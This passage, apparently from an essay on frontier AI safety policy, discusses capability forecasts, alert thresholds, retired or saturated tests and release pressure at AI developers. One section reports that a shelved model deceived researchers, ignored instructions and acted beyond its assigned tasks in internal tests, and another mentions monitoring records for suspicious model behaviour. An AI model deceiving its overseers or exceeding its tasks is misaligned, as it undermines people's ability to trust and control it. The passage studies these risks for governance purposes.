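A test result shows the developer which model to restrict or withdraw. A forecast is more useful for decisions that can still change the outcome, such as how large to make the next run, how far apart to space its tests and when to start work on new safeguards. The developer can begin preparations that take few resources while the forecast probability is low, and leave those that need more until it rises.

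According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and promised further reports. Its plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A threshold provides much less protection when a company reports crossing it in a securities filing before working out how to respond than when safeguards are already in place.

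### A release stopped by alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it did so because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

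OpenAI shelved the model because of a problem with its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, and not because it was too capable. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. Even a perfect forecast of the model's capability would not have revealed the alignment problem. Bad behaviour leaves S unchanged but can lower R, because a safeguard may depend on the model's cooperation.

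The case supports testing after training as well as before it. It also shows a drawback of testing late, since OpenAI had already paid for the training. Cancelling a release protects the public from misuse of the product, but the developer must still guard the weights and decide whether its own staff may use the model.

### Signs of a failing process

A company can follow its written rules and still lose its margin. One warning sign is that it drops an alert threshold once a model reaches it. In 2025 Anthropic used a programming task to check whether its models could do software work that takes people two to eight hours. It would rule this out if a model succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 33% and Sonnet 4 in 28%, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling the ability out.

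This is defensible, because passing one fairly easy test doesn't prove a broad ability, and both models stayed below the limit on a second set of software problems. But if a developer retires each test that a model passes, the remaining results will always look reassuring. The developer should choose a replacement test before testing the next model, and should treat the threshold as crossed if no remaining test can rule the ability out.

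Another sign is that the tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. On a set of unusual biology questions, Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, Sonnet 4 37% and Opus 4 45%, with errors of 8 to 10 points. The test's designers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic could check only whether a new model did much better than the last, and warned that this reasoning can have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. If a developer accepts any gain of up to 5 points over the previous model, scores can rise by 25 points in five releases without ever exceeding that limit. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same earlier model.

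By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and said that ruling it out required more subjective judgment than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. This was a sensible response to weak tests, because the company did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without waiting to be sure whether the model had crossed it.

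Release pressure is harder to see from outside, but dates can reveal it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was more critical of the company's changing commitments. The revision may have been justified, but when a company relaxes a requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was new analysis or the deadline.

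Hurried tests are a related sign. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and published the shortcomings, which outsiders could not have learned from the scores.

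Commercial incentives are growing stronger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic therefore has to judge whether its research has accelerated dangerously while its business depends on that acceleration. Pressure can also spread between companies. GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

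### When false alarms wear out caution

A company that acts on every doubtful result will respond to many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 20 models has crossed a threshold, and the tests flag 95% of those models and 20% of the others. Four out of five alarms will be false. Staff who have seen several expensive pauses turn out to be unnecessary will argue harder against the next one, and managers may raise the alert threshold to avoid interruptions. Customers whose harmless requests the filters keep blocking may move to a less careful competitor.

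This is a good argument against stopping a run after every weak signal, but not against precaution in general. An automatic filter works just as well after a false alarm, whereas people who have to decide on a pause each time may become less vigilant. The developer can therefore let weak evidence trigger automatic, low-effort measures and require a second, more precise test before pausing, provided it can finish that test before the model uses up the remaining margin.

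The developer also needs to find out which alarms were false. If it treats a threshold as crossed and never retests the model, nobody learns whether the first test was too sensitive, and the word "precautionary" gradually loses its meaning. A precautionary rating should come with a date for a follow-up test. If that test shows the model is safely below the threshold, the developer can remove the extra protection and take the false alarm into account when it sets the next alert.
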